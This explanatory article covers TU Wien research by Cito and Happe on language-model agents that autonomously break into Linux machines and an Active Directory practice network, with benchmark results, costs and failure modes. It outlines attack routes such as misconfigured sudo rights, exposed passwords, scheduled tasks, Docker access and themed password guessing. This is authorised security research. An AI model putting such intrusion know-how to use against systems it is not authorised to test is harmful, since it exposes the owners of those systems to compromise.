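# Jürgen Cito on large language models as autonomous penetration testers

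## Who is Jürgen Cito, and how did he come to study AI hackers?

Jürgen Cito is a professor of software engineering at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. Since 2023, he and Andreas Happe, a professional penetration tester and doctoral student there, have studied whether large language models can break into computers without human help. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text to produce text, including computer commands. Happe and Cito started with a single Linux machine and later moved to simulated company networks. Their work is relevant to whether AI could relieve a shortage of security testers and how much it could help criminals.

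Cito came to the subject from general software engineering. According to his official TU Wien biography, *Univ.Prof. Dipl.-Ing. Dr.sc. Jürgen CITO*, he studied computer science at TU Wien and received his doctorate from the University of Zurich in 2018. His dissertation was on software runtime analytics, which uses data from running programs to help the people who write them. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, and as a visiting scientist at Facebook. The conference site Researchr also lists him as a researcher and software engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company. He returned to TU Wien as an assistant professor in 2020 and has been full professor of Software and Systems Engineering since 2026.

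Most of his research concerns tools that help programmers understand large programs, and he has long been wary of automation for its own sake. When Vitt (2020) asked him about the difficulties of his field in *Meet Jürgen Cito, our new Assistant Professor for Software Engineering*, Cito answered that "automation alone will often not yield the correct outcome". He wanted engineers to be able to interpret what a machine had done for them. In his inaugural lecture in April 2026, according to TU Wien Informatics' *#README* (2026), he similarly disputed the assumption that AI will replace programmers and argued that correctness, security and reliability now matter more than before.

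The idea of using a language model to attack a computer came from Happe, who wondered one rainy weekend whether LLMs could hack systems, according to hackingBuddyGPT's documentation, *LLMs x Security*. Happe trained as a software engineer before moving into penetration testing, and had more than ten years' experience in it by 2023. The weekend project has since grown into hackingBuddyGPT, an open-source framework that Happe and Cito run with several master's students, according to TU Wien Informatics' *HackingBuddyGPT goes GitHub Accelerator 2024* (2024).

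The contribution statement in *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2025), a study of Linux machines, credits both Happe and Cito with the conception and method. Happe carried out the investigation and analysis and wrote the first draft. Cito supervised the work and helped revise the text, and Aaron Kaplan, of the Vienna company Deep-Insight AI, contributed resources. The statement covers only that paper, but it is consistent with the first AI paper, in which Happe and Cito judged their system's performance by Happe's experience as a tester. Cito is a co-designer and supervisor, and the opinions in the joint papers are best attributed to both him and Happe.

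### Penetration tests and the agent loop

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, made to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Happe and colleagues describe the tester as trying to falsify the hypothesis that the system is secure, and finding one way in is enough to do so. A vulnerability assessment instead looks for as many potential weaknesses as possible, usually without exploiting them.

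Much of the AI work concerns one step of such a test, called privilege escalation. An intruder who gets into a Linux machine often starts as an ordinary user with few rights. Privilege escalation means moving to an account with more rights on the same machine, ideally root, the administrator account, which has full control. Common weaknesses are passwords left in files and programs that ordinary users may run with more rights than they need. Testers already have scripts that collect this information, but the scripts follow fixed rules and most only produce a list. A person still has to read it, pick out the promising entry and carry out the attack.

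An LLM cannot do this by itself either, since all it produces is text. Happe and Cito therefore connect it to a harness, an ordinary program that passes its commands on to the target and records what happens. Happe (2026), in *LLMs for Offensive Security*, breaks the process into four steps:

1. The harness gives the model the goal of becoming root and requests a command.
2. The model returns a command.
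3. The harness executes it on the target machine.
4. The harness checks whether it now has root access. If not, it sends the model the history so far and requests the next command.

An LLM run in such a loop is an agent. The model works only from the text the harness sends and what it learned in training, with no direct view of the machine, so its performance depends a good deal on how much of the history the harness can send.

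### What twelve hackers told Happe and Cito

The AI experiments drew on an earlier study of human hackers. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professionals who attack customers' systems with the customers' consent. They approached security companies, finalists of public security contests and conference participants, and asked each interviewee for further contacts. Everyone had at least four years of experience in IT security, nine on average. Half worked mainly on web applications and three on red-teaming, covert attacks on a whole company with a set objective. Two specialised in infrastructure and one in industrial control systems.

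The interviews were semi-structured, with prepared questions and room for digression, and lasted 55 minutes on average. Happe and Cito used thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of the transcripts and then group the labels into themes. They each did this separately, then compared their labels and discussed the differences. They stopped recruiting when new interviews yielded no new themes.

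A sample of this kind can show how testers reason, but not how common each habit is. The interviewees came from roughly Central Europe, all were men, and none were criminal hackers. Happe and Cito kept the transcripts private because readers could have identified the speakers in such a close-knit community, so outsiders cannot check the themes against the transcripts.

Interviewees often said they chose where to look by intuition. One spoke of an organ that tingles when an operation looks fishy. When Happe and Cito asked further, the testers traced this feeling to experience from previous assignments, their own mistakes as programmers, and capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into systems prepared for the purpose. They built a mental model of how a system should behave and searched for operations that might make it do something else. Happe and Cito caution that testers who concentrate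 on the places where they have found holes before may overlook many others.

The interviewees also distinguished between searching for known weaknesses and hunting for new ones. On company networks they relied on published flaws, bad configurations and poorly guarded passwords. One said that nobody looks for zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maker, during such an assignment. This is largely because time is short. One or two people typically have seven to ten days for an internal network, and one person has two to four days for a vulnerability assessment. Testers of custom-written applications do look for new bugs, though often of a familiar type, because no public database covers the flaws of a program that only one company uses.

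Two ideas that became central to the AI work are harder to find in the interviews. In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) credit the interview study with showing that testers need human "sparring partners", colleagues who offer another approach when a tester is stuck. They also cite it as showing that testers go "down a rabbit hole", pursuing one lead for too long, and learn to avoid this with experience. The published study contains neither phrase. It does describe interviewees who worked in teams or asked colleagues for help, which Happe and Cito liken to a "human checklist". It has less about dead ends. Testers reported trouble telling meaningful errors from meaningless ones, and they often ran out of time for the slow work of decoding proprietary protocols and had to abandon it. The sparring partner is probably best understood as Happe and Cito's interpretation of their interviews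 rather than a result others can verify.

Even so, the interviews shaped the later research. If a tester's intuition is largely remembered experience, a model trained on many written accounts of past attacks might supply some of it, and Happe and Cito asked directly whether AI could take over that part. In a later abstract, Happe (2025) gave a related reason for the models' success: penetration testing relies heavily on pattern-matching, which LLMs do well. The testers' tight schedules also led Happe and colleagues to measure time and money as well as success.

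The finding about known weaknesses influenced the choice of targets. Other researchers had dismissed capture-the-flag exercises as "toy problems". Happe and colleagues replied that practitioners spend the majority of their time on such problems. The interviews do not fully support this claim, because Happe and Cito did not measure how testers divide their time, and half of their interviewees worked mainly on web applications, where finding new bugs is part of the job. The argument is stronger for company networks, where interviewees clearly relied on known weaknesses.

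The AI work departed in one respect from what the interviewees wanted. They preferred small, single-purpose tools and dismissed all-in-one products, and several said that a fully automated tool cannot replace a tester. Happe and Cito ended the study with seven opportunities for research. One was to automate the tedious check of whether a user of a web application can reach another user's data, but none was to build an autonomous attacker.

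### The first experiments

*Getting pwn'd by AI* is a five-page vision paper, a short format for early ideas. It appeared at ESEC/FSE 2023, the software engineering conference that also published the interview study. "Pwn'd" is hacker slang for having one's computer taken over. Happe and Cito began with the labour shortage. One industry survey found that the global cybersecurity workforce had grown by 11.1% in a year, while the gap between jobs and qualified people had grown by 26.2%. They asked how far LLMs could automate security testing, and said their aim was to give human testers an AI sparring partner.

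Happe and Cito used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, to decide what such a partner should be able to do. It is organised by the attacker's objective, the general methods for reaching it, and the exact way of carrying out each method. They reasoned that a useful partner must help with all three, and they split their experiments into high-level planning and low-level execution.

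For planning, they used AgentGPT and AutoGPT, two early programs in which an LLM breaks a goal into smaller tasks. They asked AgentGPT how to gain administrator control of an Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers. It produced a document listing attacks that testers commonly use, such as trying likely passwords across many accounts and abusing group policies. They then had AutoGPT draft a plan for testing a real company from outside, with the company's approval. It proposed a vulnerability scan, a search for information about employees, and phishing. When they questioned it further, AutoGPT went through the company's website and picked out possible phishing targets, but it refused to scan the network or send any messages.

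Happe and Cito judged both plans realistic and feasible. The judgement deserves some weight because it comes from an experienced tester, but nobody carried the plans out. The experiment shows only that the programs could name the right kinds of attack. Much of that information is in textbooks and public wikis, and a plausible plan may still fail on a particular network.

For the low-level experiment, Happe and Cito wrote a short Python program that let GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, run real commands on a Linux virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside another. The target was lin.security, a public practice machine with deliberate weaknesses. GPT-3.5 started with an ordinary user's rights and the goal of becoming root. After every command, the program also prompted it to look for vulnerabilities in the output and suggest how to exploit them. The prototype is called *wintermute*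 in later papers.

Happe and Cito report that the prototype "routinely" gained root, usually through overly generous rules about which programs the user could run as administrator. It also often used accounts whose passwords the system stored in an outdated, exposed way. GPT-3.5 did less well when one discovery had to lead to another. It requested a search for programs that run with elevated rights, another common weakness, but did not actively exploit the ones it found. Happe and Cito took this as a sign of weak multi-step planning, and left open whether the model or their own program was at fault. Limited memory may have contributed, because the model could take in only about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and the program simply filled this space with earlier output.

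Because the program logged every command and its output, Happe and Cito could examine where the suggestions came from. Some were clearly based on evidence. After GPT-3.5 received the list of administrator permissions, for example, it consistently proposed ways to misuse the entries on it. Others came from general knowledge of Linux, such as a well-known exploit that it recommended without first checking whether the machine was vulnerable. Invented suggestions were infrequent. The most common was to run an attack script that did not exist, probably because such scripts appear in the write-ups the model was trained on. In one run, GPT-3.5 tried to download a real testing tool from an invalid address.

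Cito and his co-author compared the experience to a tester phoning a colleague who has a very limited view of the system but many preconceptions. They thought GPT-3.5's explanations were good enough for training beginners, and noted that it rarely refused to take part. They also found it "eerie" to watch such a simple loop gain root access.

GPT-3.5 chose different commands, in a different order, and identified different weaknesses from run to run. Happe and Cito ran the same program tens of times and found that the results converged over longer runs or when they pooled several runs. They attributed the variation to the model's tendency to concentrate on one aspect of the machine, and compared this to a human tester going down a rabbit hole. Their proposed remedies included combining planning and execution in one system, having the model condense its history into a summary of relevant findings,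 and keeping a rough description of the target to check new ideas against.

The experiment showed that an LLM can take over a machine, but not how reliably. Happe and Cito do not state how many runs reached root or how many commands a typical success took, and their loop had no fixed limit on attempts. They also did not give the same task to a human tester or an existing tool. The choice of target makes the result harder to generalise. Lin.security contains several weaknesses, so the agent needed only the easiest of them. It had also been public since 2018, so GPT-3.5's training data may have included published solutions. For their later benchmark, Happe and colleagues built new machines with one weakness each, partly to rule this out.

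The prototype's developers have since described it more modestly. *LLMs as Hackers* says that it succeeded "occasionally". In netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), Happe gives the 2023 answer as "yes, sometimes" and calls the results "promising but chaotic". The difference between "routinely" and "occasionally" matters a great deal to anyone who wants to depend on such a system, and the 2023 paper contains no figures that would settle which is right.

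## Can a language model take over a single Linux machine?

To measure how often a model succeeds, Happe and Cito built a program that other researchers could rerun and a set of twelve test machines that would show which weaknesses a model can exploit. Three studies have since used the same machines. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, took over between 4 and 10 of them, depending on the set-up. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, took over all twelve every time.

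### From wintermute to hackingBuddyGPT

The program is hackingBuddyGPT, the successor to the 2023 prototype wintermute. Its main script still has the old name, according to the project documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *hackingbuddygpt*. Anyone may use and change the code under the MIT licence. Because the harness handles the routine work, a researcher can write a simple new agent in about 50 lines of code.

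In May 2024 GitHub (2024), the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, chose hackingBuddyGPT as one of eleven projects for its accelerator programme. It valued the support at nearly $400,000, made up of $40,000 in sponsorship and up to $350,000 in technology benefits such as cloud credits. GitHub described hackingBuddyGPT as an autonomous hacking partner that also tested web applications and managed Active Directory security. This overstated the project's abilities, since a later version of its documentation still labels web testing "pre-alpha" and lists no Active Directory tool. *LLMs as Hackers* discloses that GitHub also funded part of its research.

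hackingBuddyGPT usually runs the agent loop for up to 60 rounds. In each round the model can run a command on the target or test a username and password. The main choice is how the harness stores what has happened so far. It can send back the raw history of commands and outputs, dropping older parts when the text no longer fits. Alternatively, it can ask the model after every command to rewrite a short list of known facts, and then send that list in place of the history. The second method needs two model calls per round.

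The harness can also supply a hint that names the kind of weakness to look for but not how to exploit it. This imitates a tester working through a checklist or telling an AI assistant where to look. The hints for scheduled tasks were more specific and gave the location of the file or folder involved.

### Twelve machines and one professional

Happe and colleagues first posted *LLMs as Hackers* in October 2023 and revised it for two years. The journal *Empirical Software Engineering* accepted the final version in October 2025 and published it in May 2026.

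Each of the twelve virtual machines is secure except for one planted weakness. Three let an ordinary user run certain programs with too many rights. Six have a root password or login key that the user can find or guess, and two have scheduled tasks that the user can tamper with. The last gives the user access to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. The harness creates a new machine for every attempt and destroys it afterwards.

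Happe and colleagues took the types of weakness from two commercial training platforms, and two professional testers considered the selection representative of capture-the-flag exercises. The researchers left out flaws in the Linux kernel, which existing tools cover and which can crash a machine when exploited. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can find and abuse bad configurations, not whether it can discover new software bugs.

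For comparison, a professional tester with seven years of experience attempted the same 12 machines, with about five minutes for each. The tester could search the internet and download any tool, and solved 9 (75%). With hints on the remaining three, the total rose to 11 (92%). Of two conventional programs that try to automate privilege escalation, one solved 2 machines and the other solved 1.

Happe and colleagues tested two OpenAI models and two sizes of Meta's Llama3, whose weights are public. The table shows how many machines each model solved when the harness limited its input to about 8,000 tokens.

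| Model | Raw history | Raw history with guidance | Rewritten summary | Summary with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4 (33%) | 8 (67%) | 8 (67%) | 10 (83%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 (17%) | 6 (50%) | 2 (17%) | not reported |
| Llama3-70b | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) | 1 (8%) | not reported |
| Llama3-8b | 0 | 2 (17%) | not reported | not reported |

Guidance helped every model, but its source mattered a lot. Happe and colleagues also tried to generate hints automatically. They ran a standard information-gathering script and had the model pick three lines of attack from its output, which raised GPT-4-Turbo's score only from 4 machines to 5. They thought such scripts kept the agent "within the box", whereas a hand-written hint could point it to something it would not otherwise have considered, such as searching files for passwords.

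Adding selected chapters of a public hacking handbook to every request did not help GPT-4-Turbo either. It solved 5 machines with them, and Happe and colleagues concluded that the model already contained the handbook's information.

### Why the summary helped only GPT-4-Turbo

The rewritten summary doubled GPT-4-Turbo's unaided score, did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo's and lowered Llama3-70b's. The harness requested only a concise list of facts, but GPT-4-Turbo also commented on what they meant and suggested attacks to try next. In one example, it marked the unusual entry in a list of programs with elevated rights. Happe and colleagues attribute the gain to this reflection. They do not test why the weaker models failed to benefit, but one likely reason is that these models write worse summaries, and any important fact left out of a summary is missing from every later round.

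Some of the gain may come from keeping more of the history. In another run, Happe and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo keep up to 128,000 tokens of raw history, without any summary, and work for up to 120 rounds. It again solved 8 machines, 7 of them within the first 60 rounds. Most attempts used fewer than 17,000 tokens, so a moderately longer history might have been enough.

The summary was much cheaper, however. At July 2025 prices, one pass through the benchmark with summaries cost $12.32 in model fees, or $1.54 for each of its 8 successes. The run with the large memory cost $91.44, or $11.43 per success, because the harness resent the growing history in every round. The human tester had nine successes in an hour of work, which Happe and colleagues priced at an average salary of $53, or $5.89 per success. They estimated that a customer hiring a testing company would pay about $17.67 per success.

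The agent was clearly cheap to run, but these figures exclude the labour of setting up the harness, checking the results and writing them up for the customer. The omission matters most for the guided run, where the figure of only $0.79 per success doesn't include paying the person who supplies the hints.

### How the agents failed

Many failures happened after the model had found what it needed. GPT-3.5-Turbo repeatedly displayed a file containing root's password and searched the file for that password, but never tried to log in with it. In other runs, models found private login keys and ignored them. Models also failed to check whether a password they had found for another service worked for the root account, a routine check for human testers.

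All the models repeated themselves, running the same search with small changes in wording or testing a password that had already failed. Llama3-8b used more than half of its 720 rounds to search for files. It also invented actions that the harness did not offer, and Happe and colleagues had to add a workaround so that its intended commands would run.

Error messages often had no effect on what the models did next. GPT-4-Turbo downloaded a useful script but could not run it because the required program had a slightly different name on that machine, and it did not correct the name. In other cases a model chose the right attack but made a small mistake in the command, then gave up on the attack even though the error message indicated what was wrong.

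Scheduled tasks were especially difficult because the attacker must prepare something and then wait for the system to run it. In one run GPT-4-Turbo prepared the task correctly but checked for the result too early. It spent the remaining 35 rounds on other leads and never checked again. The human tester set up and watched a file that would change when the task ran.

The human tester typed fewer commands than the models and spent more time reading the output. Experience also helped the tester decide what to ignore. GPT-4-Turbo tried to exploit every program with elevated rights, including standard ones that professionals recognise from other systems and skip. The tester mostly struggled to find the right command and get its syntax right, which the OpenAI models did well. Because their strengths are complementary, the comparison supports using a model to assist a tester more than using it to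 replace one.

### Is GPT-4-Turbo comparable to a human tester?

Happe and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo's performance "comparable to human penetration testers". The unaided model took over 8 of the 12 machines, and the human tester took over 9. Even if the weaknesses on these machines were a random sample, a result of 8 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 39% to 86%. The benchmark is too small to establish that the two are equally good, or that one is better.

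The human result also comes from a single tester, and another professional might have solved 7 machines or 12. On one of the nine successes, the tester recognised a root password from an earlier machine, which Happe and colleagues acknowledge distorts the result. The time limits also differed: the tester had five minutes per machine, while a full 60 rounds with summaries took about 21 minutes of model time at the average speeds they report.

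The claim also depends on the version of the agent. With raw history and the same memory limit, GPT-4-Turbo solved 4 machines, fewer than half as many as the tester. The published table gives only one outcome per machine for each set-up, although the earlier experiment showed that results vary from run to run. The results suggest that a late-2023 model, in a good harness, could solve many of the same simple exercises as a professional under time pressure. That was still far better than the conventional tools, but the finding is now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

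### Making small models useful

Sending a customer's passwords and system details to a cloud provider is a problem for many testers. They can avoid it by using a small language model, which has published weights and under roughly 10 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so it can run on one consumer graphics card. Llama3-8b scored zero, which suggested that small models were not yet useful for privilege escalation. If they became useful, attackers could use them too.

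In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) examined why small models failed and added five known techniques to hackingBuddyGPT. One has the model analyse each output before it chooses another command. Another has it extract the important facts and reason step by step. A third retrieves relevant passages from two public hacking references. A fourth supplies a checklist of 47 information-gathering commands, and the fifth shortens the history by keeping all past commands but only the latest output.

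They ran each model three times on each of the twelve machines, with up to 40 rounds per run, and counted a machine as solved if any of the three runs succeeded.

| Model | Plain agent | Guidance only | Techniques only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B | 1 (8%) | 2 (17%) | 2 (17%) | 8 (67%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) | 2 (17%) | 8 (67%) |
| Llama3.1 70B | 2 (17%) | 4 (33%) | 3 (25%) | 10 (83%) |
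| GPT-4o mini | 1 (8%) | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) | 9 (75%) |
| GPT-4o | 5 (42%) | 8 (67%) | not reported | not reported |

The two small models went from 1 machine to 8, the same number as GPT-4o with guidance. But GPT-4o did not have the five techniques, so the result shows that a small model with them can match a large one without them, not that the models are equally capable. Counting the best of three runs also makes the agents look more dependable than they were. Probst and colleagues tested different combinations of techniques on Llama3.1 8B, and the best used the analysis step, step-by-step reasoning and retrieval. It also solved 8 machines, but it solved at least three of those in only one run out of three. Analysis was the most useful single technique, raising the guided score from 2 machines to 6 by itself.

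Without guidance, the techniques gained each small model only one machine. Probst and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was finding the weakness, and that exploiting it was easier. They use "finding" to mean both searching in the right place and recognising that what turns up is exploitable. Small models also had trouble with recognition. On 7 of the 12 machines, they located the weakness but ignored it or failed to use it. Probst and colleagues also write that no model searched files for passwords without guidance, although their results credit GPT-4o with doing so on one machine.

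They defend the hints as realistic because ordinary information-gathering tools produce similar ones. But in the earlier experiment, hints from such a tool helped GPT-4-Turbo take over one machine, while hand-written hints helped it take over four. A small model working alone would probably get much less help than the hints behind the 67% figure provided.

Guidance sometimes backfired too. One hint mentioned "bad sudo binaries", programs that the user should not have been allowed to run as administrator. Llama3.1 8B found the weakness but did not exploit it, because it treated the hint as a warning not to trust those programs.

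### Training a model for the task

A second group at TU Wien trained the model itself, using a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026). *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* was first posted in March 2026 and has since been revised. Cito and Daniel Arp are also authors.

In the first of two training stages, the small model learned to imitate 2,000 successful attacks by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger model with published weights. It learned more from attacks that the larger model had to work out for itself, with its full reasoning left in. Its success rate on separate validation machines was then 73.2%, compared with 65.2% when the larger model had been shown the solutions. Normann and colleagues had expected that showing the solutions might produce cleaner examples.

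In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the small model attacked machines itself and training strengthened the behaviour that earned rewards. Each machine held a secret that only root could read, so a program could check whether an attempt had succeeded. An attempt scored +1 for gaining root and −1 otherwise. A faster success earned up to 0.1 more, and an invalid request to the harness lost 0.05. Normann and colleagues also tried a bonus for using fewer rounds, but it encouraged the model to try familiar attacks before looking for evidence, and success on the validation machines fell from 90% to 75% as training continued.

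To keep the test cases out of training, the researchers generated new practice machines automatically. They excluded the passwords, file names and vulnerable programs used in the twelve test machines, and scanned every training example for matches. They chose the final model using separate generated machines, and ran the benchmark only afterwards. They also excluded the Docker weakness from training to see whether the model could handle a type of weakness it had not practised.

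Normann and colleagues tested every model ten times on each machine, without guidance, and counted successes within 20 rounds. The original Qwen3 succeeded in 49 of 120 attempts (40.8%), and the model succeeded in 95 (79.2%) after the first stage of training and 112 (93.3%) after the second. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120. With a limit of five rounds, the trained model succeeded in 78.3% of attempts and Claude in 66.7%.

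This study is the most reliable of the three because it includes ten attempts per machine. The trained model solved the harder of the two scheduled-task machines in all ten attempts. The human tester had failed on that machine even with a hint, as had every model in the two earlier studies.

However, the small model had been trained on that type of weakness, as it had for ten of the twelve machines. All eight of its failures came on the Docker machine, where it succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts. It found the Docker access each time and usually gained root inside a container, but could not get from the container to the machine itself. Gemma 4 31B, a larger Google model without the special training, solved the same machine in all ten attempts. Training seems to have taught the small model to recognise and exploit new examples of familiar weaknesses, but there is little sign that it learned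 to deal with unfamiliar ones.

The scores are also hard to compare with those from 2025. In the newer harness a model can issue several commands in one round, so 20 rounds may contain far more than 20 commands. The instructions made a large difference to the original Qwen3, which scored 42.1% with detailed instructions and 21.7% with minimal ones in a separate check. The trained model scored about 90% with either.

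Normann and colleagues estimate that the trained model costs about $0.002 per success, 83 times less than Claude. Compared with using Claude, the trained model recovers the $121 cost of its final training runs after about 700 successes. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that supplied the examples, succeeded in 99.2% of attempts for less than half a cent each. Compared with using DeepSeek, breaking even would take around 47,000 successes. For most testers, privacy is a stronger reason to use the small model, since DeepSeek V4 Flash is too large to run on a consumer graphics card.

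Because Claude has already achieved a perfect score, these machines cannot be used to measure further progress by the strongest models. The benchmark has also been public for long enough that newer models may have seen it in training. Every test machine has a weakness, so none of the three studies shows whether an agent can recognise a secure machine and avoid reporting problems that do not exist, as a working tester must.

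## Can a language model take over a company network?

A language model can take over a company network if the network is badly maintained, nobody is defending it and the attacker starts inside. In early 2025, Happe and Cito's agent captured one to three user accounts per two-hour run on a practice network of five servers. In 2026, a newer version with newer models took over the whole network in three of five runs.

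Both experiments imitate an assumed breach test, a penetration test that starts with the attacker already inside the company network. Companies order such tests because they expect an intruder to get in eventually and want to know how far they could go. Both experiments target an Active Directory network, which groups users and computers into one or more domains. Each domain has a domain controller, a server that stores login data for all the domain's users. The usual goal is the domain administrator account, which controls everything in the domain.

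### Why a network is harder than one machine

One weakness was enough on each of the twelve Linux machines, but an attacker on a network usually has to combine findings from several computers. For example, a file on one server may contain the password for an account on a second, and that account may reveal a weakness in a third.

Mistakes also matter more. Active Directory can lock an account after several wrong passwords, including guesses that are off by one character. Some attacks work only part of the time and may crash the server, which closes off every route through it. Others require the attacker to be listening when a user connects to a shared folder.

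In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) argue that tidy artificial tests leave out most of these complications. They used Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public, deliberately vulnerable practice network maintained by the security company Orange Cyberdefense. It has three domains, five Windows servers and about 30 users named after characters from *Game of Thrones*. Scripts imitate the users' activity every few minutes. No complete list of GOAD's weaknesses exists, so the researchers could count the accounts the agent captured but could not calculate the share of weaknesses it found.

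### How Cochise works

The agent, Cochise, divides the work between a planner and an executor. hackingBuddyGPT uses a single loop, which would have to carry along hours of output in a test this large.

The planner keeps a task tree, a nested to-do list in plain text that also records what the agent has learned. The idea comes from PentestGPT, an earlier system in which a person typed the commands that the model suggested. The tree starts with only two or three tasks. After each task, the planner updates the tree, selects the most promising next step and writes out the details that step requires, such as a username and password.

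The executor works on that one task in the usual agent loop for up to ten rounds, running its commands on an attack machine inside the network. The harness stops any command still running after ten minutes, which is long enough to observe the simulated users' activity. The executor then reports to the planner, and the harness discards the executor's memory and starts a fresh executor for the next task. This keeps the executor's input short and confines its misunderstandings to a single task, but anything the planner leaves out of the tree is lost.

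The agent had some help from its instructions. They included a list of likely usernames, which a real attacker would have to collect beforehand, the year the accounts were created, and advice on the syntax of certain tools. This advice steered the agent somewhat toward one attack, because it included the exact name of a tool for obtaining one type of crackable login data. The agent captured an account with that attack.

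### Six runs in 2025

In the first experiment, Happe and Cito used OpenAI's o1 as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor. o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The researchers stopped after six runs, when two in a row had produced no new accounts or leads. Three security experts reviewed the logs. An account counted as captured only if the agent obtained its readable password or successfully used its stolen login data.

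| Run | Accounts captured | Leads left unused | Model cost | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | $18.30 | $6.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | $9.30 | $4.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | $25.83 | $8.61 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | $35.68 | $35.68 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | $16.89 | $16.89 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | $32.93 | $32.93 |

Every run captured at least one account, but the 11 successes involved only five different accounts. Happe and Cito do not report that any run gained control of a domain, the final goal in the agent's instructions.

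They put the cost at $17.47 per account by averaging each run's cost per account, which gives a run with one success the same weight as a run with three. Dividing the total cost of $138.93 by the 11 accounts gives a better estimate of $12.63. Those 11 include accounts captured again in later runs, and the cost per distinct account was about $28. Spending more did not help, since the two most expensive runs captured one account each. The o1 planner made up 94% of the cost.

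Happe and Cito compare the agent's average cost of $11.58 per hour with the $100 to $300 that testing companies charge. But no human tester attempted GOAD under the same conditions, so the study can't show whether the agent is also cheaper per weakness found.

The journal version of *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025), published that August, extends the comparison to five models. In a replication report with the same title, Happe and Cito (2026) list the five set-ups, each run six times: o1 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o alone, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's Qwen3 as an example of a small model. The data still include the original six runs, whose average cost changes only from $23.16 to $23.28. According to the project documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, o1 did best. Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse but cost only about $2 an hour, and DeepSeek-V3 captured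 few accounts and cost about $0.10 an hour.

### What the agent did that a scanner would not

Cochise read documents in shared folders and tried what it learned on other computers. Conventional scanners run fixed checks, so they may report that a shared folder is open to everyone, but they do not read the documents inside. Cochise found and retrieved three files that might contain passwords. The first was a script with a user's login details, which the agent recognised every time it examined the file. The second was a letter from one user to another that hinted at a password. GPT-4o picked out the two names but did not connect them to user accounts or try the hint as a password. The third contained an encrypted password, and the agent's attempts to write a program to decrypt it failed.

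This is probably the most useful result for working testers. In the earlier interviews, interviewees described searching shared folders for sensitive information as tedious but promising work. An agent that reads every file could take over part of it, even if it misses some hints.

The agent also adapted its password guesses to the target. It tried common patterns such as a season followed by a year (its instructions had supplied the year), and when it recognised the *Game of Thrones* names, it added titles and slogans from the series. Happe and Cito considered this adaptation particularly valuable, and testers they spoke to informally agreed, but Happe and Cito do not say whether any of the themed guesses worked.

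Because GOAD is public, the models could have learned its details in training. Happe and Cito searched the logs for signs of this, such as the agent using a password it had not yet discovered, and found none. This makes simple copying unlikely, but published guides may still have influenced which attacks the models tried first.

### Where it stalled

On average, 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid. Many had missing or invented options, so the tools rejected the commands with an error message. Others had correct syntax but unusable input, such as stolen login data in a format the tool could not read. One password-cracking program failed in 32 of 34 attempts, nearly always for this reason.

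The agent still made progress because it could often fix its mistakes. It corrected commands after reading the error message, switched to another tool or installed missing software. Mistakes were harder to fix when the message was misleading, as when a tool reported a wrong password as a network error. Each executor started without memory, so executors often had to relearn the same tool's quirks.

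The planner sometimes assigned the executor login data to crack without including it, so the executor had to search for it or steal it again. In every run, the planner also went down at least one "rabbit hole", which Happe and Cito define as assigning the same task repeatedly, for example more than five times in a row. These tasks included decrypting the password file and cracking a password that was too strong. Happe and Cito suggest a rule that forces the planner to switch to another lead after a set number of attempts.

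The replication report lists several other attacks that narrowly failed, which Happe and Cito call "almost there". In one, the agent directed a suitable attack at a real server but used the wrong domain. In another, it listed user accounts with passwords in their descriptions but did not notice the passwords. It also prepared a phishing campaign, although the practice network had no mail server and no real people to deceive.

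### The 2026 results

In *Cochise*, a paper for the software engineering conference ASE 2026, Happe and Cito (2026) present a smaller, revised version of the agent. The main addition is a shared store where the planner and executor record findings and captured accounts. Happe and Cito had suggested something similar in 2025 to fix the missing login data. They ran the new version five times with each of two models, Google's Gemini-3-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

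| | o1 and GPT-4o (2025) | Gemini-3-Flash (2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts per hour | 0.9 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| Model cost per hour | $11.58 | $1.75 | $21.35 |
| Cost per account, averaged over runs | $17.47 | $0.11 | $0.74 |
| Runs that captured all three domains | not reported | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Both models captured at least one domain in every run. Claude captured accounts more than twice as fast as Gemini, but Gemini captured all three domains just as often, at about a twelfth of the hourly cost. Five runs are too few to tell how reliable either model is, since three successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

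The number of accounts per hour rose about 17-fold with Gemini and 41-fold with Claude, but these increases don't cleanly measure how much the models improved, because the harness changed at the same time and nobody ran the old models in the new version. Agents also tend to gain accounts in batches, since one that takes over a domain controller can copy the login data of every user in the domain. GOAD had also been public for longer by 2026, and the newer paper does not report a search for signs of prior knowledge like the one in 2025.

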